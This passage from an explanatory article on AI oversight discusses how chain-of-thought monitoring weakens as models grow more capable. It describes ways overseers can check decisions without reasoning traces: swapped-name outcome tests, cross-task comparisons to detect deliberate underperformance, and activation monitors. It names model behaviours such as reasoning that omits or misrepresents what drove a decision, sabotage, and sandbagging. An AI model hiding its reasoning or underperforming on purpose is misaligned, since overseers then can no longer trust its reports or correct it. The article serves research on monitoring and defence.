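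OpenAI's November 2026 study, which Pachocki co-authored, supports him on pretraining, but it also found that some architectural changes matter, so the critics were right to ask about the design. It remains unclear how much the looping contributed in Astra's case. There is hardly any dispute left about the overall direction. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they become more intelligent, and Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute report that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

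Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability. Under a European code of practice, developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office. OpenAI published its results, including unfavourable ones. Korbak and colleagues also asked developers to weigh the results when deciding whether to release a model, and suggested that they might return to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training. OpenAI says that it will not accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, and has promised to explain its approach later. Until it names the limit, outsiders can't check whether a future model has crossed it.

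### Checking decisions without the CoT

For decisions that need no written steps, an overseer can compare outcomes. The employer's test with swapped names uses only the verdicts, so it works even if every CoT omits or misrepresents the name's influence. In OpenAI's intervention tests, the researchers likewise use the answers to learn whether a change had an effect, then check whether the monitor could have learned this from the CoT.

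Such comparisons need many similar cases and some idea of which feature to vary, so they suit hiring, lending and other decisions that a model makes thousands of times. They are of little use for detecting a single act of sabotage. Comparing performance across tasks may reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose, for instance if it fails problems that are easier than others it solves. But the model could also just be weak at the problems it fails.

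Activations offer evidence about computation that the text leaves out, as the race and gender directions did in the hiring experiments. A monitor that reads activations could look for similar evidence while a model works, even when its CoT is empty. OpenAI is investigating such monitors. Pachocki hopes to combine them with CoT monitoring and "confessions", a technique his essay groups with monitors that directly access the network's internals.

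Training an activation monitor requires examples of decisions whose causes are known. Comparing outcomes can supply some, such as applications whose acceptance rate over many runs changes sharply when the name is different.
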